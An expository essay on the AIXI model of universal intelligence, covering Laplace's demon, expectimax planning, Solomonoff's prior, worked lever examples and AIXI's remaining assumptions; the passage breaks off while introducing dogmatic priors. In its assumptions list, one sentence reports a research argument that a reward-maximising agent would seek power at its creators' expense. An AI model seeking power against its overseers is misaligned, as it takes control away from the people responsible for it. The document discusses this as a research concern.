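# AIXI and the all-knowing agent: what the model stops assuming, what it still assumes, and where it falls short

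## The all-knowing observer and the agent that knows its world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that enters a world it knows nothing about and learns to act well in it, given unlimited computation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000. No machine can run AIXI, so researchers have mostly proved theorems about it and compared practical designs with it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, calls it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The report adds that even a superintelligent machine would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because it would start from incomplete knowledge, measure with finite precision, and run into logical questions that no program can settle. The limits on knowledge apply to AIXI, but the limits on computation do not. An older ideal is a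 mind with no limits of either kind.

### Laplace's demon, taken apart

In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything in it. If it could also analyse all those data, he wrote, one formula would cover both the planets and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present in its eyes". Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon.

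Laplace took the idea from astronomy, and a case he tells at some length shows how much goes into a prediction. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one body, and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. To do better than that, Alexis Clairaut needed Newton's law of gravity, the positions of the comet and of Jupiter and Saturn, which pull it off course, and then what Laplace calls "immense calculations". He arrived at early April 1759. (The comet came a few weeks sooner.)

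In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) name three abilities of the demon. It has dynamical omniscience (it knows the true law), observational omniscience (it knows the true starting state) and computational omniscience (it can work out any later state arbitrarily fast). An all-knowing agent has to act, so it must also know where in the world it is, a fourth requirement that Laplace had no reason to mention.

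1. The laws, meaning the rules by which each state of the world leads to the next.
2. The starting state, exact and complete.
3. Its own place in the world, meaning where its influence enters and where its information comes from.
4. Unlimited calculation, enough to draw every consequence from the rest.

"Omniscient observer" describes an idealised reasoner that knows the laws and the starting state and can compute everything that follows from them. It is not a technical term in AIXI theory.

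Laplace's intelligence only observes the world, so the question of its own place in it doesn't arise unless we put it inside the universe it predicts. David Wolpert proved that it must fail in that case, and Scientific American has described his proof.

Longley's *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon* distinguishes the claim that the present leaves only one possible future from the claim that some procedure can work that future out. A world might have a single lawful future that no step-by-step procedure could find. Longley imagines one demon powerful enough to survey all possible histories and pick out the lawful one, and a more modest demon that takes measurements and follows an algorithm. "Unlimited calculation" could mean either the first demon's powers or the second demon's algorithm with endless time, and AIXI needs more than endless time.

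Laplace made little use of the demon after introducing it. He goes on to say that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, that the only difference comes from our ignorance, and that probability is relative partly to that ignorance and partly to what we know. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), an essay that also divides the demon into laws, data and computation, goes further and calls the demon a straw man, with the need for probability as Laplace's real point. Either way, probability is the tool for a mind that lacks some of the four gifts, and AIXI relies on it throughout.

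### A loop of actions and percepts

Unlike the demon, which only predicts, an agent must also act. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent and its world take turns. At step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment, which is whatever receives the action, returns a percept $e_t$. The percept consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. Formally, an environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

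Hutter remarks on this symmetry, but the reward breaks it. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime, while the environment has no such task. He justifies this difference on practical grounds, since humans would eventually be on the environment's side of the interaction and would want to dictate what counts as good.

The loop is very general because Hutter's environments may depend on the whole history, so a key the agent picks up at step 3 can open a door at step 3 million. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, usually assume instead that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*).

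The loop also assumes that the agent is outside its environment. The agent sends actions through one channel and receives percepts through another, and nothing in the environment can change how the agent works.

### The informed planner

Now suppose the agent knows the true environment, which Hutter writes as $\mu$. He calls the agent that makes the best use of this knowledge AIμ. Aslanides calls it the informed agent in *AIXIjs*, a website of demonstrations. It could also be called an "informed planner", since it only has to plan.

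The distribution $\mu$ combines the world's laws and its starting state. If the world is deterministic and the planner knows it completely, every probability in $\mu$ is 0 or 1. The planner then learns nothing from its percepts and could list all its actions in advance. Otherwise, some probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Hutter allows that the world may really involve chance, or that it may be deterministic with some of its details hidden. The informed planner therefore can't always predict the outcome, though it knows the correct probabilities. Frigg and colleagues point out that the demon could do no better in a universe with real chance.

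The planner looks ahead to a horizon, the last step $m$ that counts. Write $h$ for the history so far and $V^*_\mu(h)$ for the most reward the planner can expect from there on. Then

$$V^*_\mu(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)\,\big[\,r+V^*_\mu(h\,a\,e)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward inside the percept $e$, and the value is 0 once step $m$ has passed. For each action, the planner averages over the percepts that might follow, weighting each by its true probability and adding the best it can expect afterwards. Then it takes the action with the highest average. Written out in full, the choice at step $t$ is

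$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\mu(e_t\ldots e_m\mid h,a_t\ldots a_m).$$

Computer scientists call this alternation of maximising and averaging expectimax.

In a simple example, the world lasts two steps, and at each step the agent presses a left or a right button. Pressing left at the first step gives a reward of 3, and either button then gives 1 at the second. Pressing right at the first step gives no reward, but a lamp lights up, red or blue with equal probability. If the lamp is red, left gives 10 at the second step and right gives 0. If it is blue, left gives 0 and right gives 4.

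The planner works backwards. The best it can get is 10 after red and 4 after blue. The two colours are equally likely, so pressing right first is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 = 7. Pressing left first is worth 3 + 1 = 4. The planner therefore presses right, although an agent with a horizon of one step would press left to get the 3.

The order of the maximum and the sum also matters. If the agent had to choose its second press before seeing the lamp, its best choice after pressing right would be to press left, for an average of ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5. Seeing the lamp first adds the other 2 points. The formula includes them because it takes the maximum over the second action inside the sum over the first percept.

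Chess is the same procedure on a much larger tree. The opponent is part of the environment, and $\mu$ gives the probability of each reply. In Hutter's version, each step is one move and the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would play terribly. An agent that looks past the end of the game plays as well as possible against that opponent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, count chess, go and backgammon among the problems that infinite computation makes trivial, because an agent can expand the game tree to the end and work back. Hutter writes that the unrealistic assumption of a completely known deterministic environment "has trivialized everything".

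It has done so only on paper. Hutter imagines an agent that exchanges around $2^{16}$ bits with its world at each step, over a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps. A single step then has about $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept, while the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. The model avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computation.

Unlimited computation doesn't remove the need to know the environment $\mu$. Hutter observes that it makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody can write down the environment a car drives in. Leike makes the same distinction between planning problems, where the optimal policy is mathematically clear and only the computation is hard, and learning problems, where the agent has to find out from experience what its environment is.

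### Programs, their lengths and the questions they cannot settle

To reason about worlds that nobody has described, one needs a language in which every candidate world has a description. Hutter uses computer programs.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules, a head that reads and writes symbols, and an unlimited tape. Hutter models a deterministic agent and its environment as two such machines. Each reads what the other writes and has a private work tape that the other cannot read. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program, which is a string of bits.

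Programs are strings of bits, so their lengths can be used to measure complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine, the reference machine, output $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. For a million coin flips, the shortest program is usually about as long as one that contains the flips. Exceptions are rare because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A different reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates between the two machines.

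An environment also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. This can be tiny even when the data look impossible to compress. Hutter assumes that the real world has percepts full of noise but rules that compress well.

No program computes $K$, however. To find $K(x)$, one would run all the short programs and see which of them print $x$, but some will still be running after a billion steps, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this halting problem for every program. Suppose that such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong. Deciding whether a program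 halts can also mean settling a mathematical conjecture. A program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, will halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

A quantity is computable if some program produces it, exactly or to any desired accuracy, and then halts. Limit computability is a weaker condition. Leike and Hutter describe it through anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any point to give a preliminary answer. That answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough. The halting problem is limit computable. An algorithm can run the program in question, answer "runs forever" while it keeps going, and switch to "stops" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and is right in the end, but an observer who reads "runs forever" can never be sure of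 it. Guesses at $K(x)$ behave similarly, since they can only decrease as shorter programs for $x$ finish.

An ordinary computer cannot approach quantities that are not limit computable. Doing so would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research.

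This distinction affects even the informed planner. According to Leike and Hutter's analysis, a planner that comes within a chosen margin of the optimum in a known environment is computable, but they establish only that the exactly optimal planner is limit-computable. The difficulty comes from possible ties between actions. Suppose the values of two actions agree to a billion decimal places. They may be equal or differ at the next digit, so a planner that must choose the better action has to keep calculating, while one that accepts a loss of one part in a million can stop after a handful of digits. Longley's modest demon has the same problem. If it tests whether some quantity exceeds one half, and the quantity is exactly one half, it never stops measuring.

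Hutter states that the planner's policy is computable as long as $\mu$ is computable and the actions, percepts and horizon are finite. The two statements are compatible because computability depends on the form in which the planner gets the probabilities. It can compare two values directly if the probabilities are exact fractions, but if it gets only better and better approximations, it may never be able to tell that two values are equal.

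### Belief before and after evidence

An agent that doesn't know its environment can still hold a list of candidates and give each one a weight. The weights it starts with are its prior, the weights after it has seen some evidence are its posterior, and the candidates with some prior weight make up its hypothesis class. Bayes' rule leads from prior to posterior. If the candidate $\nu$ has weight $w(\nu)$ and gave the latest percept the probability $\nu(e)$, then its new weight is

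$$w(\nu\mid e)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(e)}.$$

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the lamp is fair or always red, and gives each possibility a prior of one half. The lamp then lights red three times in a row. A fair lamp does this with probability 1/8 and an always-red lamp with probability 1, so the posterior is 1/9 for fair and 8/9 for always red. A single blue light would then reduce the probability of "always red" to zero permanently. A prior of zero is also permanent, so an agent that started with no weight on "fair" would never come to believe it, however many blue lights it saw. Aslanides therefore requires every candidate's prior weight to be strictly between 0 and 1.

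Bayes' rule does not specify the prior. Hutter notes that symmetry sometimes determines it, as with dice, but he thinks only Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is general enough to supply a prior in every situation. Program length quantifies this preference.

### Unlimited calculation without the laws

A thought experiment by Frigg and colleagues bears on how much an agent with unlimited computing power needs to know the laws. They give Laplace's demon two apprentices who can calculate as well as it can. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but has only noisy measurements of the starting state. The Freshman also has noisy measurements, and his law is slightly wrong.

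The Senior and the Freshman both try to predict the fish population of a pond. If $r_t$ is the population in week $t$, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the Freshman's law is $r_{t+1}=4r_t(1-r_t)$. The true law, which the Senior uses, has a small extra term, but over one week the two laws never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues picked a random starting state, surrounded it with 1,024 points to represent measurement uncertainty, and ran all the points forward under both laws. The two resulting clouds of points overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but were almost completely separate after eight. By then the Senior could no longer predict the exact population, but her probabilities were still sound. The Freshman gave high probability to things that did not happen and almost none to what did. This is a single simulated case, but the paper also gives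 a general mathematical argument that the problem isn't limited to this example.

The Freshman had unlimited computing power, but he never compared his forecasts with observations of the pond. If he had kept a range of candidate laws and reweighted them by Bayes' rule as data came in, the wrong law would have lost its weight, provided that the true law was among the candidates. He only had to forecast, whereas an agent has to act while it is still learning. Leike points out that trying things in order to learn means giving up reward and may lead the agent into traps it can't escape.

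AIXI starts with less knowledge than either apprentice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes an agent that initially considers every possible environment, treats the world as a black-box computer, and has to work out which program is running. AIXI replaces the informed planner's $\mu$ with a weighted mixture of all computable environments. LessWrong's entry on AIXI places it at the border between the problems that unlimited computing power would make simple and those that would stay complicated regardless. Hutter built it to answer how an agent should act if it no longer knows the laws and starting state of its world but still has unlimited computing power.

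## AIXI: acting in a world with unknown laws and starting conditions

AIXI chooses actions as the informed planner does, but replaces the true environment $\mu$ with a weighted average of all computable environments. Hutter presented the idea in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He called the model AIξ, after the Greek letter ξ (xi) that he used for the average, and described it as a union of two existing theories. Sequential decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known, and algorithmic information theory measures objects by the length of the programs that produce them. Ray Solomonoff had used program lengths to predict sequences as early as 1964. Hutter extended this method from passive prediction to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. His 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence set out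 the full theory.

### A weight for every program

In AIXI, each candidate world is a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. Solomonoff's rule gives a program of $\ell$ bits the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and each extra bit halves the weight.

The rule can be pictured as feeding a universal machine fair coin flips instead of a written program. The chance that the first $\ell$ flips spell out one particular program is $2^{-\ell}$. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the universal prior of a string as the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. As long as no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights can't add up to more than 1. They actually add up to less, because some sequences of flips leave the machine running forever without printing anything more. This shortfall matters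 little, since the agent only compares actions with each other.

The rule combines Epicurus's principle of keeping every theory that fits the observations with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Hutter's slides use emeralds to show why Occam's razor is needed. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds found until 2020 are green, and later ones are blue" fit every emerald found before 2020 equally well. Written as a program, the second theory needs extra bits for the date and the colour change, so it starts with less weight.

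In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) uses a counting argument to explain why the weight should fall by exactly half for each bit. The argument treats all programs of up to $L$ bits as equally likely. Adding bits that a program never reads doesn't change what it does, so a program of $l$ bits has about $2^{L-l}$ longer copies. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore has about a thousand times as many copies. Hutter calls this a proof of Occam's razor, but it assumes that our world is a random draw from all computable worlds. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, though, because if all sequences of bits were equally likely, the next bit would be a fair coin flip whatever had come before, and nobody could learn anything.

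AIXI learns by dropping every program that printed a different percept from the one that arrived, while the remaining programs keep their weights. This is Bayes' rule for programs that give every percept a probability of 0 or 1.

Deterministic programs can also represent chance. For the lamp that lights red or blue at random, the mixture contains a family of programs that share an opening of $c$ bits and then read the colours off the bits that follow, one bit per light. After $n$ lights, the programs in this family that match the colours seen so far have a combined weight of $2^{-c-n}$. A program for "always red" keeps its full weight as long as the lamp stays red, so each red light doubles its weight relative to the random family, as Bayes' rule requires.

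Hutter's example of hidden order works in the same way. The string 11001001000011111101101010 looks like coin flips but is the start of π in binary. A coin-flip program needs an opening plus one bit for every digit, while a program for π has a fixed length. Suppose the π program is 200 bits longer than the coin-flip program's opening. The two hypotheses then have equal weight after 200 digits, and after 220 digits π is favored by about a million to one.

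### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With $t$ for the current step, it is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

- $a_t$ is the action to choose now. The actions $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ are already in the history, and $a_{t+1}$ to $a_m$ are possible later actions.
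- $o_ir_i$ is the percept at step $i$, made up of an observation and a reward.
- $m$ is the last step that counts.
- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is the reference machine, and $U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the series of percepts that it prints when it runs $q$ on those actions.
- $\arg\max$ picks the action for which the expression after it is largest.

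The last sum is new. For each imagined future, it adds up the weights of the programs that would print the real percepts up to now and the imagined ones from now on. Everything to its left is the informed planner's expectimax, with this sum in place of $\mu$. The weights of the surviving programs no longer add up to 1, but dividing by their total would change the value of every action by the same factor, so the formula omits the division.

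Many later papers use an equivalent form with probabilistic environments instead of deterministic programs. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the hypothesis class, $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of the environment $\nu$, and the double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the agent fed in. AIXI is then the optimal policy in the environment $\xi$. In other words, it is an informed planner for an imaginary world that is the average of all the candidates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) specifies the class technically as all environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below.

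Hutter calls the horizon $m$ the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Simply making it infinite can fail. Suppose an agent can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt l$ consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day off. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With an infinite lifetime, working one more day always makes the next holiday longer, so the agent works forever and its total reward is 0. The informed planner fails in the same way. The usual remedy is to fix a lifetime or discount later rewards, and either choice determines how far ahead the agent looks.

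### Two levers and three programs

Suppose that an agent has two levers, left and right, and two steps in which to pull them. Only three programs have any weight. Program A is 3 bits long and always pays 1 for left. Program B is 5 bits long and always pays 1 for right. Program C is 6 bits long and pays 1 for left on the first step and for right on the second. All other pulls pay nothing. (In the real model, infinitely many other programs would share the remaining weight.)

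The weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, which gives odds of 8:2:1, or probabilities of 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11.

If the agent pulls left first, it gets a reward of 1 under A or C, with a probability of 9/11. It can then delete B. A is still eight times as likely as C, so the agent pulls left again and succeeds with a probability of 8/9. If the first pull pays nothing, only B survives, and the agent pulls right for a certain reward of 1. Altogether, pulling left first is worth

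$$\frac{9}{11}+\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{8}{9}+\frac{2}{11}\cdot 1=\frac{19}{11}.$$

If it pulls right first, it gets 1 only under B, with a probability of 2/11, and then gets another 1 by pulling right again. Otherwise A and C survive, and pulling left succeeds with a probability of 8/9. The value is

$$\frac{2}{11}+\frac{2}{11}\cdot 1+\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{8}{9}=\frac{12}{11}.$$

AIXI therefore pulls left. (The one-line formula gives 19/64 and 12/64, because it doesn't divide by the total weight of 11/64.)

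| Program | Length | Probability | Pays for | AIXI gets | Informed planner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 8/11 | left, left | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 bits | 2/11 | right, right | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/11 | left, right | 1 | 2 |

The informed planner knows which program is running and always gets 2. AIXI doesn't know, so its average is lower by 3/11. It loses a point under B because it guesses wrong at the start, and a point under C because C behaves just like A until it is too late to avoid the loss.

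The same 3/11 is the most reward AIXI would give up to learn which program is running. Suppose a third lever gives 0.8 on the first step and also displays the name of the program. An agent that cared only about the first step would pull left, which gives 9/11, or about 0.82, on average. Over two steps, the third lever is worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and left only about 1.73, so AIXI would pull the third lever, giving up a little immediate reward for the information. If the third lever gave only 0.7, AIXI would pull left. Genewein and colleagues stress that this balance between exploring and collecting reward needs no extra rule. AIXI doesn't seek novelty for its own sake, and it stops exploring when more information would add less reward than getting it would sacrifice.

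### Laws, starting state and location

The programs in this example are simple rules, but a program for a world like ours must specify the laws, the starting state, and how to find the agent's percepts in the resulting world. If the agent acts, the program must also specify where its actions enter that world.

Hutter's 2009 paper separates these parts for an observer that only watches. One program generates the whole history of the universe as a long string, which he compares to a high-resolution 3D film. A second program extracts from this string what a particular camera records. The best theory is the pair of programs that reproduces the recordings so far with the smallest total length.

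The comparison has to count the second program, because a theory can have very short laws and still be useless for prediction. For example, a very short program can print the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). Every finite string appears somewhere in its output, including a complete description of our universe, but specifying where that description starts takes about as many bits as the description itself. AIXI needs no special rule to count these bits, because its programs have to print the agent's own percepts, not just a universe that contains them somewhere.

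Hutter also estimates how many bits it takes to locate an observer. By his rough count, about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of particle physics and gravity would fill about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. On these figures, locating the observer takes less than one percent as many bits as describing the laws.

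Making one part shorter can also make another longer. A model of the planets with the Sun at its centre has simpler laws than one with the Earth at its centre, but it needs a longer second program because astronomers watch from a moving Earth. The Sun-centred model is the better theory if its simpler laws save more bits than the change of coordinates adds.

AIXI gets none of these parts in advance and never has to work them out separately. Only a program's length and the percepts it prints affect AIXI's choices. Many programs may match every percept so far but differ about some distant part of the starting state, and AIXI keeps them all until that difference affects a percept. AIXI can therefore do without the exact starting state that the demon needs, as long as some program prints the right percepts.

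That is still a strict test, since a single wrong bit eliminates a deterministic program. Approximate theories survive in longer programs that add corrections. Hutter handles Newton's mechanics this way in his 2009 paper, by adding the length of a table of errors to the length of the theory. The Freshman's slightly wrong law of the fish pond could stay in the mixture the same way, but its program would need another correction for each time the law failed. A program with the true law needs a few more bits at the start, but none to correct errors in the law.

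### Why prediction errors run out

Solomonoff proved a bound on how quickly the mixture finds a good program when the agent only predicts. Suppose that the true sequence of bits $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ comes from a deterministic program, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest such program. That program is never deleted from the mixture, so the mixture gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, however long the sequence becomes.

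The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities that the mixture assigned to each bit in turn. Each time the true next bit had a probability of one half or less, the product fell by at least half. The product can't fall below $2^{-K}$, so this can happen at most $K$ times. A predictor that always picks the more likely bit therefore makes at most $K$ mistakes, or 1,000 for a program of 1,000 bits, even if the sequence never ends.

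Hutter derives a finer version of this result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and since $(1-a)^2\le-\tfrac12\ln a$ for any probability $a$ above zero,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the bits before $x_t$. An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the mixture becomes practically certain of each next bit.

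If the true source $\mu$ involves chance, nobody can predict every bit, but the mixture's probabilities approach the true ones. Solomonoff's bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu),$$

up to a constant, where $\mathbf E_\mu$ is the average over sequences drawn from $\mu$. The reason is similar. The source $\mu$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ in the mixture, so the mixture never gives a sequence less than that fraction of its true probability. Each bad forecast uses up part of this margin on average, and the margin is finite.

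If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. The expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is then below 35,000, however long the sequence runs. The bound doesn't limit when these errors happen, so some may come late.

Hutter gives a related bound for decisions. Suppose each prediction leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and a predictor based on $\mu$ has an expected total loss of $L$. The universal predictor's expected loss exceeds $L$ by at most $2\ln2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\ln2\cdot K(\mu)}$. With $K(\mu)$ again at 1,000 bits and $L$ at one million, the extra loss is at most about 54,000, or roughly 5 percent. He concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution, apart from the computation it requires.

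### Is it too expensive to locate the agent?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel object to the number of bits a hypothesis needs to locate the agent. The laws of physics give no observer a special place, so a hypothesis also needs what they call bridge rules. These translate the state of the universe, such as a quantum wavefunction, into the pixels of the agent's camera, and translate its motor signals back. Kosoy and Appel suspect that bridge rules take more bits than the laws. If so, the prior's preference for simple worlds loses some appeal, because an environment with simple laws can still take many bits to describe.

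This estimate and Hutter's 111 bits measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Hutter counts the bits needed to pick one person from a list of people. He leaves out the program that would find the people in the raw state of the universe and convert the signals in one person's nerves into a string of bits. He mentions the observer's powers of perception separately but excludes them from the estimate. The complete second program could be much longer than 111 bits, and neither paper measures its length.

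Kosoy and Appel also give the obvious reply to their own objection. Even if the bridge rules take thousands of bits to describe, Solomonoff's bound implies that they can cause only thousands of mistakes in prediction, and a camera delivers that many bits in a fraction of a second.

They give several answers to this reply. One is that practical learning algorithms may need an amount of data that grows faster than the length of the hypothesis, and may also have to test more hypotheses. Another is that the prior gives too much probability to strange locations. It takes about as many bits to specify how to read percepts off a random clump of dust as off a robot's camera, so AIXI initially assigns about equal probability to being either one.

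A third answer concerns events that are simple to describe in terms of the agent's percepts but complicated to describe physically. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels turn black. A hypothesis in which physics continues as before until the picture turns black, and then something else happens, is only slightly longer than the hypothesis without that exception. Both predict the same percepts until the first black picture, so AIXI will be less sure than it should be about what a towel does. Solomonoff's bound limits how often such exceptions can mislead a predictor, but not how much harm a single mistake can do.

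The reply is convincing for an agent that only has to predict, but the strongest counter-argument is about acting. Kosoy and Appel describe a game in which the agent must enter a password of $n$ digits and gets a reward only if the password is right. A six-digit password takes about 20 bits to describe, but guessing it may take a million attempts. An observer who tried to predict the password bit by bit as someone typed it would make at most about 20 mistakes.

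Hutter had found the same difficulty in his own model. If only one of $N$ outputs is correct and the others give no reward, any agent that doesn't already know which one is correct may fail $N-1$ times before finding it. The number of errors then grows like $2^{K(\mu)}$ instead of $K(\mu)$. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake and can rule out programs with half of the total weight, whereas a failed action may rule out only one program. When AIXI uses its actions to predict a deterministic sequence, Hutter can prove only a bound of order $2^K$. He suspects that the true number of errors is closer to $K$, because he could not construct a sequence that causes many more.

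Convergence also guarantees less for an agent. Hutter shows that $\xi$ approaches $\mu$ along the history that the agent's own actions produce. AIXI therefore comes to predict the consequences of its actions correctly, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is optimal in this precise sense, but that it doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment.

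In the lever example, an agent that always pulls right gets 2 under program B, where AIXI gets only 1. But it gets nothing under A, and its average is 5/11, compared with AIXI's 19/11. No policy gets 2 under all three programs, because that requires pulling left first under A and right first under B. The stakes are higher in Hutter's HeavenHell example, where the first action leads either to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward ever again. Two candidate worlds differ in which action leads to which outcome, so whatever an uninformed agent chooses, it gets no further reward in one of them.

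One consequence is that no other policy can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, since every weight is positive. Hutter regards this property, called Pareto optimality, as necessary but not sufficient for an optimal agent. He also made the stronger claim that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, though in his 2003 account he says explicitly that he expects this but has not proved it.

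An agent can be the best on average over all computable worlds and still need a lot of help in ours. Hutter imagines installing AIXI in a humanoid robot. The robot would know almost nothing at first, not even how to see or move, and would need a teacher to guide it with rewards. Without a teacher, he writes, it would run out of battery.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. Their informal definition is that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

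$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the sum includes every computable environment $\nu$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the total reward that the policy can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments count for more, and each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's share of the score.

A miniature version of the measure uses the three lever programs as its only environments. With the weights 8, 2 and 1, AIXI scores 19. An agent that always pulls left scores 17, one that flips a coin scores 11, and one that always pulls right scores 5. The informed planner would score 22, but it is excluded because it uses a different policy for each program, and the measure requires a single policy that starts with no information about which program is running.

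AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure uses the same average that AIXI maximises, so the score isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The measure is a proposed definition of intelligence, and AIXI is the agent that follows from it. Genewein and colleagues report the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant standard for systems that have to be useful in ours. Narrowing the set of worlds would meet that objection, but would require strong assumptions about which worlds matter.

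### What AIXI still assumes

AIXI doesn't need to know the laws of its world, the starting state or its own location. It still depends on five assumptions.

1. The world is computable. Some program must produce the true percepts, or their true probabilities. If none does, the true environment is not in the hypothesis class, and the convergence bounds no longer apply.
2. Someone has chosen the reference machine. Program lengths depend on it, and the constant by which two machines differ can matter a great deal to an agent that has to act.
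3. The reward signal and the horizon are given. AIXI learns how to get reward, but it doesn't decide what deserves one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the model to other goals, partly because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.
4. A clean boundary separates the agent from the world, just as it does for the informed planner.
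5. Computation is free and unlimited. AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

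## When the prior misleads: dogmatic beliefs and traps

AIXI starts without the laws of its world, but it starts with a reference machine, and the choice of machine can build strong beliefs about the world into its prior. The choice hardly affects a predictor, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

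### The dogmatic prior

The usual mixture $\xi$ gives some weight to every computable environment. A weighted average of $\xi$ and any single computable environment $\nu$ still does, so it is also a universal mixture, and some reference machine corresponds to it. Whoever picks the machine can therefore put almost all of the prior weight on any computable environment they choose.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior.

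1. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ for as long as the agent's actions agree with $\pi$. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this state hell.
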